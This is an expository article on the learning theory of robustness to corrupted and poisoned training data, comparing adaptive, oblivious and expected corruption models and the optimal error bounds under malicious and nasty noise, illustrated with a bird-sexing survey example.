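# Adversarial and expected robustness to corrupted training data

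## Learning from a dataset that is partly wrong

Robustness to corrupted training data is the ability of a machine learning method to produce an accurate classifier even when some of its training examples are wrong. Statisticians have worked on the problem since Peter Huber's study of contaminated samples in 1964, and computer scientists since 1985, when Leslie Valiant added errors to the mathematical model of learning he had proposed a year earlier. A method's adversarial robustness is how well it does against the worst corruption of a given size, and its expected robustness is how well it does on average over the corruptions that someone considers likely.

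Errors get into training data in several ways. Annotators hurry and click the wrong button. Programs that assign labels automatically, such as those that read a photograph's caption, repeat the same mistake wherever the same wording occurs. Text scraped from the web contains the errors of the people who wrote it and of the people who copied them. Attackers also poison data, and they may need to alter only a little of it. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) cites earlier work in which altering 1% of the labels on emails was enough to defeat commercial spam filters.

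### The clean problem

Suppose an Arctic wildlife survey wants a program that tells from a photograph whether a bird is male or female. Six in ten of the birds are eiders, sea ducks whose males have brighter plumage. The other four in ten are phalaropes, small waders whose females are brighter. Each photograph has one correct label, assigned by the target function, c. The program will be tested on correctly labelled photographs drawn from the clean distribution, D, which determines how often each kind of photograph appears.

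The learner is the algorithm that produces the program. It has no direct access to D or c. It receives a sample of n photographs drawn independently from D, together with their labels, and returns a hypothesis h, a rule that assigns a label to any photograph. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, liken the sample to a window onto the distribution. A larger sample shows more of the distribution but can still be unrepresentative.

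What counts is the error on new clean examples:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], for x drawn from D.

Accuracy is one minus this number. Performance on the sample itself is poor evidence, since a learner can memorise every label in it, wrong ones included, and still do no better than guessing on the next photograph. Guessing without data sets the floor, chance, which is an accuracy of 1/2 with two equally likely labels and 1/K with K of them. (In many real tasks two inputs that look the same have different correct labels, so that some error is unavoidable even with perfect data. That is a separate difficulty from corruption, and supposing that the photograph settles the bird's sex keeps it out of the way.)

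With clean data, a simple method works well. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and removes every candidate that disagrees with any example. A candidate with error above ε agrees with a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Summing over the list, the probability that any such candidate survives is at most the length of the list times e^(−εn). For a million candidates, 1,000 examples and ε = 0.02, this bound is about 0.002, so every remaining candidate is almost certainly at least 98% accurate.

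Most useful classes of rules are infinite, so counting the rules doesn't show how hard a class is to learn. The usual substitute is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for each possible assignment of the two labels, the class contains a rule that produces it. A richer class has a higher VC dimension and needs more clean examples, and if the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

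A learner that discards every candidate rule that disagrees with any example will discard the correct rule if even one label is wrong. It can instead keep the candidate that disagrees with the fewest examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that this method, given unlimited computing time, keeps the error within a constant multiple of the fraction of bad examples, even if an adversary chose them. This guarantee is very useful when 1% of the examples are bad, but may be useless when 40% are.

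### Ways to alter a sample

The corruption rate, η, is the fraction of training examples that have been or may be altered. Some authors treat it as a cap, so that at η = 0.4 a sample of 1,000 contains at most 400 altered examples. Others treat it as the probability that each example is altered, independently of the rest, which gives between about 370 and 430 altered examples in 95% of samples. For samples of this size, the choice of definition makes little difference, and the kind of alteration matters much more.

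The simplest kind of corruption changes the label and leaves the photograph alone. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, sort random label errors by what the probability of an error depends on. It may be the same for every photograph, or it may depend on the true label, as when annotators mistake male birds for females more often than the reverse. It may also depend on the photograph, as when annotators err mostly on distant birds, or on both. Other corruptions degrade the photograph but keep the label, and these are harder to correct. They show that if a fixed random rule corrupts only the labels, the learner's problem is equivalent to the clean problem with different penalties for mistakes. If the rule also affects the inputs, the set of candidate classifiers changes as well, and the classical method of adjusting the penalties no longer fully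 corrects for the corruption.

An adversary may be able to do more than relabel. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give exact budgets for replacing examples, adding them and removing them:

- An adversary who replaces examples may swap up to ηn of them, photograph and label together, for anything at all, including pictures that D would never produce.
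- An adversary who adds examples may insert ηn/(1 − η) of them. The odd-looking formula makes the bad share of the enlarged sample come out at η: to 600 clean photographs and a rate of 0.4 it allows 400 additions, for a total of 1,000.
- An adversary who removes examples may delete ηn of them, which at the same rate cuts a sample of 1,000 down to 600.

Removing examples can mislead a learner even though every remaining label is correct. Suppose the adversary deletes all the phalaropes. Every remaining bright bird is male and every remaining drab bird is female, so the data give no reason to prefer the correct rule to this simpler one. The simpler rule will give the wrong answer for every phalarope encountered in the survey. An adversary who can replace examples can delete the same ones and put false examples in their place.

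Added examples can do harm even when they are correctly labelled. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary that looks at a clean sample and inserts more points, all with their correct labels. This adversary can push the error of all known optimal algorithms for binary classification above the optimum, because these algorithms rely on the examples being drawn independently and the adversary's choice of points destroys that independence. Adversaries also differ in when they act, whatever kind of change they make. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first, while an oblivious one alters the distribution before the sample is drawn.

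### Corruption after training is a different problem

In the machine learning literature, "corruption robustness" usually means a trained model's accuracy on corrupted inputs, rather than its robustness to corrupted training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested classifiers that had been trained on clean photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption to the test images, including blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity, and defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over such corruptions. They contrasted this with adversarial robustness, by which they meant accuracy under the worst small change to a test image, tailored to the classifier being tested.

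The distinction between average and worst case applies to both corrupted test images and corrupted training data, but the two problems are different. Classifiers tested on corrupted images learn from good examples and then have to label pictures that are hard to read, whereas a learner with corrupted training data has bad examples to learn from and clear pictures to label. Success at one task implies little about the other. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of birds whose sex was mislabelled might be unaffected by fog but still get the sex wrong.

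Bennouna and colleagues use the security terms "poisoning" for corrupted training data and "evasion" for perturbed inputs. They note that, besides happening at different times, poisoning changes a fraction of the examples drastically, whereas evasion changes potentially all of them slightly. The distinction is imperfect, since slight noise, such as background chatter in speech recordings, also occurs in training data. Official terminology still separates the two. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and an OECD summary of their scheme lists evasion and poisoning separately.

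### Four hundred wrong labels

Suppose the Arctic survey collects 1,000 photographs, 600 of eiders and 400 of phalaropes, with equal numbers of males and females of each, and 400 of the labels are wrong. Because there are only two labels, a learner with a list of the wrong ones could reverse them and recover a fully correct dataset. The difficulty is that it has no such list. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), addresses the same problem in a procedure where people answer questions to help check AI systems. It assumes that they are wrong on at most a small fraction of the questions and that nobody knows which.

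The errors may be random. Suppose the annotators labeled every bird correctly, and a faulty program then reversed each label with probability 0.4, regardless of the photograph. A learner has to choose between the correct rule and the plumage rule, which calls every bright bird male and every drab bird female. The correct rule agrees with about 600 of the labels. The plumage rule is right about eiders and wrong about phalaropes, so it agrees with about 360 of the eider labels and 160 of the phalarope labels, or 520 in all. If the learner picks the rule that agrees with more labels, it picks the correct one.

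Suppose instead that no program interfered, but the annotators all believed that bright birds are male. They label every eider correctly and every phalarope wrongly, which again makes 400 errors. The plumage rule now agrees with all 1,000 labels, and the correct rule with only 600. A learner that picks the rule matching the most labels will choose the plumage rule and get 60% of new photographs right. Another ten thousand photographs from the same annotators would only add support for the wrong rule. The sample also shows no sign of the errors. It still has equal numbers of "male" and "female" labels, and a simple rule fits all of them, so estimating the corruption rate from that fit would give zero.

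This is systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of input. UK AISI observes that enough sampling will overcome random noise in people's answers, whereas the remedy for systematic error is to ask different questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can also lead to systematic errors when they check the output of AI models more capable than themselves. The UK AISI post adds that an error rate holds only for a particular mix of inputs. The plumage rule, for example, was wrong on 40% of the survey's photographs but would be wrong on every photograph from a colony of phalaropes. A reader of the post asked how to verify a bound on human error where no true answers exist for comparison, and the reply was that one can sometimes get more accurate answers with larger teams, more expertise and more time. Those answers help to estimate the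 error rate but do not make it certain.

Finally, an opponent may have caused the 400 errors by looking through the correctly labelled sample and choosing which labels to reverse. There are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 400 photographs out of 1,000. The opponent can choose all the phalaropes, which gives exactly the dataset that the annotators' misconception produced, or he can choose any pattern of 400 errors that the coin could have produced. He can also reverse the labels on just 200 of the phalaropes, which is enough to make the correct rule and the plumage rule agree with 800 labels each. That leaves him 200 reversals to use in whatever way would most mislead this particular learner.

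The corruption rate is 0.4 in every case. How accurate can a learner be on new, correctly labelled photographs if the errors came from the coin, the annotators' shared belief or the opponent, and how accurate can it be if their source is unknown?

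## What adversarial, iid and expected robustness mean

The faulty program and the mistaken annotators in the Arctic survey both applied one fixed rule to each photograph, whatever the other photographs showed. The learner therefore received independent draws from a single distribution other than the clean one. Statisticians call such corruption iid, for "independent and identically distributed". The program did the learner no harm, but the annotators led it to the plumage rule. An opponent could have done no worse, because the learner had only two rules to choose from.

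The usual contrast between adversarial and iid corruption does not separate harmful cases from harmless ones. It conflates three choices: what may change in the data, what the corrupter sees before changing it, and whether the learner has to withstand the worst corruption or do well on average across several.

### Three separate choices

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, define the permitted changes with a cost function ρ(x, y), the cost of changing example x into example y. The adversary can make any changes whose average cost over the n examples is at most 1. If ρ is 1/η for every change, the adversary can replace up to ηn examples with anything. If ρ is 1/η for changing a label and infinite for changing a photograph, the adversary can only change labels.

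The kinds of change an adversary can make affect how much corruption an attack needs. In the survey, an adversary who can relabel has to reverse just over 200 phalarope labels to make the learner prefer the plumage rule. One who can only add photographs needs just over 400 mislabelled phalaropes, or 29% of the enlarged sample. One who can only delete must remove all 400 phalaropes just to make the two rules tie. These differences amount to a factor of two at most, and something similar holds more widely. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. It proves that an adversary who only adds examples needs at most twice the corruption rate of one who replaces them to make the problem about as hard, and that one who only removes examples needs barely more than twice.

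Seeing the data and choosing which examples to corrupt are separate powers, so some adversaries fall between adaptive and oblivious. Under malicious noise, chance determines which examples the adversary may replace. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) adopts a version in which the adversary then sees the entire dataset before choosing the replacements. Blanc and Valiant describe a version in which examples arrive one at a time and the adversary sees only the earlier ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the entire dataset and also chooses which examples to corrupt.

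The third choice is whether to judge a system by its worst case or its average. Konstantinov and Lampert give the usual reason for using the worst case, which is that a system that works against a strong adversary also works under any milder conditions the adversary could have imitated. The alternative is to assign probabilities to the possible corruptions and take an average. The first two choices don't determine this one. For example, one can consider the worst rule that a mechanical labelling program might follow, or average over the strategies of adversaries who study the sample.

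### The definitions

Write A for the learner, S for a clean sample of n examples from D, and A(S) for the hypothesis that the learner returns. Let C(S) be the set of samples into which the adversary may turn S. An adaptive adversary looks at S and picks the member of C(S) that hurts most, which gives

adaptive worst case = E over S ~ Dⁿ of [ sup over S′ in C(S) of error(A(S′)) ].

E stands for an average, and sup (the supremum) for the largest value that the error takes or approaches. The formula gives the error on clean photographs after the adversary has corrupted a clean sample as harmfully as he can, averaged over samples.

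An oblivious adversary has to act on the distribution instead. Let C(D) be the set of distributions into which he may turn D. A distribution D′ belongs to this set if one can draw examples in pairs, the clean member from D and the altered member from D′, so that the average price of the change is at most 1. When every change costs 1/η, this means that the members of a pair differ with probability at most η. Then

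oblivious worst case = sup over D′ in C(D) of [ E over S′ ~ (D′)ⁿ of error(A(S′)) ].

The two operations now come in the opposite order. As Blanc and colleagues put it in their 2021 paper on adaptivity, the question is whether "for all" and "with high probability" can change places. To withstand the oblivious adversary, a learner must succeed, for every altered distribution, on most samples from it. To withstand the adaptive one it must succeed, for most clean samples, on every permitted alteration of them. (Blanc and Valiant state both quantities for the probability that the learner's output passes a yes-or-no test. The test can ask whether the error exceeds a given level, so the translation is easy.)

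Expected robustness needs one more ingredient, a corruption prior π. It assigns probabilities to corruption rules κ, each of which takes a clean example and returns a possibly altered one, with or without the toss of a coin. If κ(D) is the distribution of examples after rule κ has done its work, then

expected robustness = E over κ ~ π of [ E over S′ ~ κ(D)ⁿ of error(A(S′)) ].

Expected robustness replaces the supremum over distributions with an average over rules. The rule κ is drawn only once and applies to the whole sample. All three quantities are errors, so lower values are better.

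"Expected robustness" is not a standard term. Most papers use the terms stochastic, random or average-case noise, and Blanc and colleagues, in their comparison of nasty and malicious noise, use "benign" for noise that affects all examples in the same way. These terms usually refer to a single rule of a known form, such as random classification noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped. This is the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on one rule. The general formula also allows for uncertainty about which rule corrupted the data.

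As long as the prior contains only permitted rules, the error under expected robustness is never larger than in the oblivious worst case, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The oblivious worst case hardly ever exceeds the adaptive one, because an adversary who sees the sample can imitate one who does not by replacing each clean example with its altered partner from the pairs described above. *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), gives this argument and doubles the budget because the number of differing pairs fluctuates and may somewhat exceed ηn.

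The oblivious worst case does not require an opponent either. Bahng and Zhang point out that statisticians arrived at it because they worried that the real distribution might lie slightly outside the family their method assumes. Nobody has tampered with the data, but the statistician does not know in which direction the assumption fails and wants a method that copes with every direction. The survey's annotators fit this description, because they have no wish to mislead and the learner does not know what they believe.

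### Huber's mixture

Peter Huber's contamination model, which dates from his study of 1964, shows how little the word "iid" guarantees. The learner receives independent draws from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution, ε is the corruption rate and Q is any distribution at all. The learner does not know Q, and the model contains no prior over it. A method counts as robust only if it does well whatever Q may be. So Huber's model is an oblivious worst case, with an adversary who adds examples and removes none.

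If ε = 0.4 in the survey and Q produces only mislabelled phalaropes, a sample of 1,000 contains about 360 eiders, 240 correctly labelled phalaropes and 400 mislabelled ones. The plumage rule agrees with about 760 of these labels, and the correct rule with about 600. The learner therefore almost certainly picks the wrong rule even though the data are iid, and a larger sample makes this more likely.

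The models that recur in the literature make the three choices as follows.

| Model | What may change | What the corrupter sees | Standard of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels, each with the same probability | Nothing | Average over the random flips |
| Agnostic noise | Labels | The distribution | Worst case |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels | The whole sample | Worst case |
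| Huber's contamination | Additions | The distribution | Worst case |
| Malicious noise | Examples that chance selects | Earlier examples, or the whole sample | Worst case |
| Nasty noise (strong contamination) | Any examples | The whole sample | Worst case |

In agnostic noise, the labels come from some function g that differs from the target function on at most a fraction η of inputs. The annotators' misconception fits this definition exactly, where g is the plumage rule.

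Papers sometimes define the same name differently. Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination" as another name for strong contamination, in which the adversary sees everything, while most authors reserve it for the mixture. "Oblivious" also varies in meaning. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), an oblivious adversary chooses the bad examples before the clean ones are drawn but may coordinate them with each other, so the sample need not be iid. In Blanc and Valiant's definition, the adversary alters the distribution, and every example is drawn independently from the result.

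### What a look at the sample is worth

For some algorithms, an adversary who can study the data is more dangerous than one who cannot. Blanc and colleagues give a deliberately artificial example in the 2021 paper. An algorithm receives a string of zeros and ones from fair coin tosses and accepts if the number of ones is divisible by 100. If the string is long, an oblivious adversary, who cannot see it, can barely move the probability of acceptance from about one in a hundred. An adaptive adversary, who can see it, can count the ones and get whichever answer he wants by changing at most 50 tosses.

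A simple remedy is to collect a much larger sample, let the adversary corrupt it, and then run the algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary can still make the number of ones in the large sample divisible by 100, but he can't control whether the same is true of the part the algorithm uses. He has to corrupt the data before that part is chosen, and the random choice disrupts the precise coordination his attack relied on.

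Blanc and Valiant prove that this works for every algorithm and every price list of the kind described above. Suppose that an algorithm uses n examples and performs to some standard against the oblivious adversary. Collect

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

examples instead, and run the same algorithm on n of them, chosen uniformly at random without replacement. Its performance against the adaptive adversary then differs by at most ε from its performance against the oblivious one, where performance means the probability that the output passes any given test. The letter d stands for the degree of the cost function, the largest number of different things into which the adversary may turn a single example, including leaving it alone. If he can only reverse one of two labels, or only delete, d is 2. If he can replace an example with anything, d is the number of possible examples, but only its logarithm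 enters the formula. The O hides a constant, and ε is here the permitted discrepancy, unlike in Huber's mixture.

Even after subsampling, some adaptive attacks do not look like any oblivious attack, which is an obstacle for the proof. Suppose the clean data are tosses of a fair coin and the adversary may change half of them. The adversary looks at the sample and changes the less common outcome to the more common one, so the learner sees only zeros or only ones, each half the time. A random pair from the corrupted sample is then always (0, 0) or (1, 1). Independent draws from a single altered distribution could not produce this, since a distribution that sometimes gives 0 and sometimes 1 would also give mixed pairs.

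But an oblivious adversary could get the same result by privately tossing a coin and then committing to either the distribution that always gives 0 or the one that always gives 1. Blanc and Valiant show that such a randomised plan can always imitate the subsampled attack to within ε. This is enough because the best of the oblivious attacks the plan chooses from does at least as much damage as the plan does on average.

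To construct the plan, they reveal k randomly chosen members of the corrupted sample and treat each possible outcome as a separate case. In each case, the remaining examples in a small subsample must be almost independent, which requires k to be of order n² ln d / ε². They must also follow a distribution that an oblivious adversary is allowed to choose. This second condition may fail because each case describes only some of the samples and may look more heavily corrupted than the budget allows. There are roughly dᵏ cases, and the resulting discrepancy is about n√(k ln d / m). Keeping it below ε requires m to be of order n² k ln d / ε², and substituting the value of k gives the theorem's formula.

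The formula is of no practical use for choosing a sample size. For a learner that uses 1,000 photographs, an adversary who reverses labels and a discrepancy of 0.1, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ photographs before multiplying by the constant. This is an upper limit that covers all algorithms, and most sensible ones need far fewer. One of the partial results from 2021 explains why. Blanc and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data and never individual examples, withstand adaptive adversaries without subsampling. The survey's learner is such an algorithm. It uses only the share of the labels that each rule matches, and an adversary who has studied the sample can shift these shares barely more than one who altered the distribution in advance.

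The 2021 paper also settled the case where the adversary can only add examples, for all algorithms, and conjectured that subsampling would work in general. Additions were easier because the adversary can choose from the same possible additions whatever the clean sample contains. The effect of a deletion depends on which examples the sample contains, so the general case needed a new proof.

Vallinayagam and colleagues obtain a much tighter comparison for deciding between two known distributions. Up to a constant factor in the number of examples, an adaptive adversary with corruption rate η is between oblivious adversaries with rates just below and just above η in difficulty. They also show that for some pairs of distributions, a tiny relative increase in η raises the number of examples needed by a polynomial factor, and a test tuned to a rate slightly below the true one can fail completely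 as the sample grows. On such problems, a small error in the assumed corruption rate does more harm than letting the adversary see the data.

### Tasks in which seeing the data helps

"Equivalent" in Blanc and Valiant's title means equivalent up to a polynomial increase in the number of examples, and some tasks require an increase. The simplest case is one they construct, restated here with birds. Suppose the survey is meant to estimate the number of birds in a colony, and individual birds are recognisable in photographs. In a colony of 10,000, a random sample of 300 photographs will almost certainly show some bird twice, while in a colony of a million it probably will not. Repeats therefore make it possible to estimate the population roughly, using a number of photographs on the order of its square root.

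Suppose an adversary can remove half of the data. If he must decide which birds to hide before seeing the photographs, the remaining birds still turn up twice, and sooner than before. If he can see the photographs first, he can delete the repeats. Among 5,000 photographs of a colony of 10,000 birds, about 2,000 share a bird with another photograph. He may delete 2,500, so he can leave a set with no repeats, as a far larger colony would. Blanc and Valiant prove that no method can then estimate the colony's size to within a constant factor unless the number of photographs is on the order of the population. This difficulty does not come from a large d in their general formula, since d is only 2 for deletions.

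Canonne and colleagues found the same effect in a standard statistical problem. The data are points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, and the task is to tell whether the distribution's centre is the origin or lies at least a distance α away. For some values of α and the corruption rate, such as when both are close to one over the square root of the dimension, the tester needs some number n of points against an oblivious adversary and about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one. In 10,000 dimensions that means roughly a million points against a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap remains when the adaptive adversary can only add points, so it comes from his view of the data.

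Canonne and colleagues note that the gap vanishes if the task is to estimate the centre instead of testing it. They also give evidence that it vanishes for testing when the algorithm has to run in a reasonable time, because fast algorithms seem to need the larger number of points even against the weaker adversary. They point out that if an oblivious adversary is weaker, keeping the training data secret is a partial defence against poisoning. Blanc and Valiant read their own theorem as showing that secrecy helps little. The two views are compatible, because a polynomial factor that is small to a theorist may use up the whole budget of whoever collects the data.

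With infinitely many possible examples, the gap can become infinite. After Blanc and Valiant's theorem first appeared, *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructed a family of distributions that is learnable despite oblivious additions but not despite adaptive ones, with any amount of data. Each distribution puts most of its probability on one uninformative point, spreads a little evenly over a finite set, and puts a very small amount on an "indicator" that identifies the set. A learner with clean data can identify the distribution once the indicator appears in its sample.

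An adversary who sees the sample and can delete points removes the indicators. The sets can be so large that the other points never repeat, and then a sample from a huge set looks the same as a sample from a much smaller part of it. An adversary who can only add points looks at what came from the true distribution and adds what a rival distribution would have produced, so that the sample supports both equally well. This does not contradict the theorem, because ln d is infinite here, so the formula requires an infinite m. Lechner and colleagues themselves call the problem somewhat contrived.

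None of these three tasks is classification. Canonne and colleagues think a gap in the number of examples unlikely there, because choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements copes with even the nastiest noise. Computing time might still have made a difference, and at first sight it does. Blanc and colleagues, in the comparison of nasty and malicious noise, assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. They then construct, for any ratio r, a problem with uniformly distributed inputs on which a fast algorithm tolerates malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. (If the learner has to cope with every distribution of inputs, the two kinds of noise are again equivalent.)

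This gap comes from the nasty adversary's power to choose which good examples to remove. That is a difference in the changes it may make, not in its view of the data. By Blanc and Valiant's theorem, nasty noise is equivalent to oblivious replacement, and malicious noise is equivalent to Huber's oblivious additions. These equivalences also hold for fast algorithms, because they rely on subsampling, which keeps a fast algorithm fast.

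### Where the benefit of iid errors comes from

For classification, whether the corrupter has seen the sample makes little difference. Corruption that is iid but follows an unknown rule is about as harmful as adversarial corruption if that rule may be the worst one. The survey's simple learner already shows this pattern at η = 0.4, though how much error the worst rule can force on any learner is a separate calculation.

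The learner's error is 0.4 against an adaptive opponent, who can make it adopt the plumage rule. Independence does not reduce this error in the oblivious worst case, because a corruption rule that reverses the label of every phalarope stays within the budget and has the same effect.

Suppose next that the learner's designers can exclude most rules because they know the errors came from the faulty program, whose rate of reversal is unknown but at most 0.4. The standard is still the worst case, but only over the remaining rules. With 1,000 photographs, the learner picks the wrong rule in fewer than one sample in ten thousand, even at a reversal rate of 0.4, so its error is practically zero. This improvement comes entirely from excluding the other rules.

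Regression offers a more striking example. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) is about fitting a linear formula to data in which some measured outcomes are wrong. In this field, "oblivious" means that the errors are independent of the inputs, which is a stronger condition than the word describes in the rest of the literature. Under that condition, an estimate can get arbitrarily close to the truth, given enough data, even when most of the outcomes are wrong. Under Huber's model or strong contamination, this is impossible for any fixed share of bad data, however small.

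Suppose the designers cannot exclude the annotators' misconception but consider it unlikely. They assign a probability of 0.9 to the faulty program with its rate of 0.4, and 0.1 to the shared belief about bright birds. The learner's error is close to zero in the first event and 0.4 in the second, so its expected robustness is 0.04, a tenth of the worst case for the same data and algorithm. Equal probabilities would give 0.2, and a prior with all its weight on the most harmful rule would give the oblivious worst case.

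More data does not lower the 0.04, because the designers are unsure about the whole dataset at once. Either all the phalaropes have wrong labels or the program tossed its coin throughout. If each photograph instead went to the program with probability 0.9 and to the annotators with probability 0.1, 46% of phalarope labels would be wrong. That is still a minority, so with ten thousand photographs the learner would almost always find the correct rule.

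## Why worst-case corruption limits accuracy

If an opponent can reverse 400 of the 1,000 labels, the survey's learner learns the plumage rule and gets 40% of new photographs wrong. A different learner could reduce this to 20%, but no learner can go lower, however much data it has, because the opponent can make two different truths produce the same data.

### Two truths, one dataset

Suppose one photograph in the survey, x*, accounts for a share p of the clean distribution. The learner has to allow for two target functions, f₀ and f₁, that differ only on x*, which f₀ labels male and f₁ labels female.

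Suppose an adversary can only reverse labels, at a rate η of 0.1, and p is 0.2. In 1,000 examples, x* appears about 200 times. If f₀ is correct, all 200 labels start as "male" and the adversary changes 100 to "female". If f₁ is correct, they start as "female" and the adversary changes 100 to "male". Either way, the learner receives 100 labels of each kind for x* and correct labels for everything else. A million examples would give 100,000 of each kind, and the learner still couldn't tell which target is correct.

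To do this, the adversary has to reverse half of the labels at x*, which takes a budget of p/2. The largest p he can manage is therefore

p = 2η.

Under malicious noise, chance picks the examples that the adversary may replace, so he can't choose to overwrite the correct labels at x*. He can only match them with wrong ones. A share 1 − η of the examples stays clean, and x* makes up a share p of those, so correct labels at x* have a total share of (1 − η)p. The adversary spends his whole η on copies of x* with the wrong label. The two kinds balance when η = (1 − η)p, or

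p = η/(1 − η).

With η = 0.1, this gives p = 1/9. Of 1,000 examples, 900 are clean, and 100 of those show x* with the correct label. The adversary's 100 examples all show x* with the wrong label. The result is smaller than 2η because reversing a label both removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one.

A learner that gives x* a fixed label has error p under one of the two targets. If it instead returns a randomized hypothesis that tosses a fair coin whenever it meets x*, the error is p/2 under both targets. No other probability does better in the worst case, because answering "male" more than half the time increases the error if f₁ is correct, and answering it less than half the time increases the error if the other target is correct. The hypothesis has to toss the coin again for each new photograph. A learner that tosses once during training and keeps the answer has the same error on average,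 but half the time its error is p.

An oblivious adversary can do all of this too, because the attack depends on how common x* is and not on which examples were drawn.

### The smallest errors a learner can guarantee

For fixed answers, empirical risk minimization, which picks the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, does as well as the argument allows. The correct rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, which make up at most a fraction η of the sample, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most a fraction η. Under malicious noise, the worst case is that all these disagreements fall on clean examples. Clean examples make up 1 − η of the sample, so the error among them is η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the adversary has also overwritten up to ηn clean examples, and the chosen rule may be wrong about all of them, so its error on the original sample can reach 2η.

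Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1993 that the best possible error for fixed answers under malicious noise is η/(1 − η). In 2002, Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise and showed that the corresponding limit is 2η.

The lowest achievable error for randomized hypotheses took longer to find. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and four colleagues showed that no learner can get below half of Kearns and Li's figure under malicious noise. They could approach that half only with a sample larger than the set of all possible inputs. With a sample of reasonable size, they reached 6/7 of Kearns and Li's figure. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closes the gap with a learner that, for any ε, has an error of at most η/(2(1 − η)) + ε and needs on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the candidate rules.

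This learner keeps a weighted pool of candidate rules. In each round it looks for a candidate that, if correct, would make the current hypothesis too inaccurate, and adds it to the pool. After on the order of 1/ε rounds, no such candidate remains. To label a photograph, the final hypothesis usually draws seven rules from the pool and takes a majority vote, but with probability 3/19 it uses a single rule. Its answer is nearly certain when almost all the rules in the pool agree, and equally likely to be either label when they split evenly.

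If the adversary can change only labels, a randomized hypothesis can get the error down to η, for example by copying the observed label frequencies. If 70% of a photograph's labels are "male", the hypothesis answers "male" with probability 0.7. Its chance of being wrong then equals the share of that photograph's labels that are wrong, whichever sex is correct. Averaged over all photographs, this is at most η, which matches the error from the coin toss at x*, where p/2 = η. Few real photographs appear often enough for a learner to estimate these frequencies, but Blanc shows that it is enough for the hypothesis to correlate with every candidate rule at least as strongly as the labels do, a condition called multiaccuracy in research on algorithmic fairness.

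Some papers on agnostic noise obtain an error of about η with fixed answers, half the limit, because, as Blanc points out, they measure error against the corrupted labels instead of the correct ones. By that measure, the plumage rule makes no errors on photographs that the survey's annotators have labelled.

### Why nasty noise costs more

A nasty adversary can also remove clean examples. Blanc proves that the best error is then 3η/2 if the learner doesn't know the input distribution, and the proof explains the extra η/2.

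In one example, any photograph in a collection may have either label, whatever the labels of the others. Two photographs are common, each with a share of about η, and the others are all equally rare. The adversary turns nearly all the examples of the first common photograph into copies of the second and labels these copies incorrectly. He leaves only as many examples of the first as there are of each rare photograph, and gives those the wrong label too.

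Suppose η is 0.1, the sample has 1,000 examples, and there are 800 rare photographs. The photograph that received the false copies now appears about 200 times, with its labels evenly split. The learner can do no better than guess its label at random, and since the photograph makes up a tenth of the clean distribution, this adds 0.05 to the expected error. The hidden photograph appears about once, like each of the 800 rare ones. The learner can't pick it out, so its best policy is to accept the labels of all these photographs. It then gets the hidden photograph wrong, which adds another 0.1. The total expected error is 0.15, or 3η/2.

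A learner that knew how often each photograph ought to appear would detect that one it expected about 100 times was almost absent. It could toss a coin to label that photograph too, and its error would fall to 0.05 + 0.05 = η. Blanc proves that, in general, a learner can get within ε of η if it knows the input distribution. A large enough set of untampered, unlabelled photographs also suffices. It is not yet known whether an algorithm can achieve this quickly.

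The table gives the optimal errors without the small excess that shrinks with more data. "Label-only noise" covers agnostic noise and nasty classification noise.

| Corruption | Answers | Optimal error | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.4 | Reaches 1/2 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Fixed | η/(1 − η) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 | η = 1/3 |
| Malicious noise | Randomized | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.33 | η = 1/2 |
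| Nasty noise | Fixed | 2η | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | η = 1/4 |
| Nasty noise, inputs' distribution unknown | Randomized | 3η/2 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.50 | η = 1/3 |
| Nasty noise, inputs' distribution known | Randomized | η | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | η = 1/2 |
| Label-only noise | Fixed | 2η | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | η = 1/4 |
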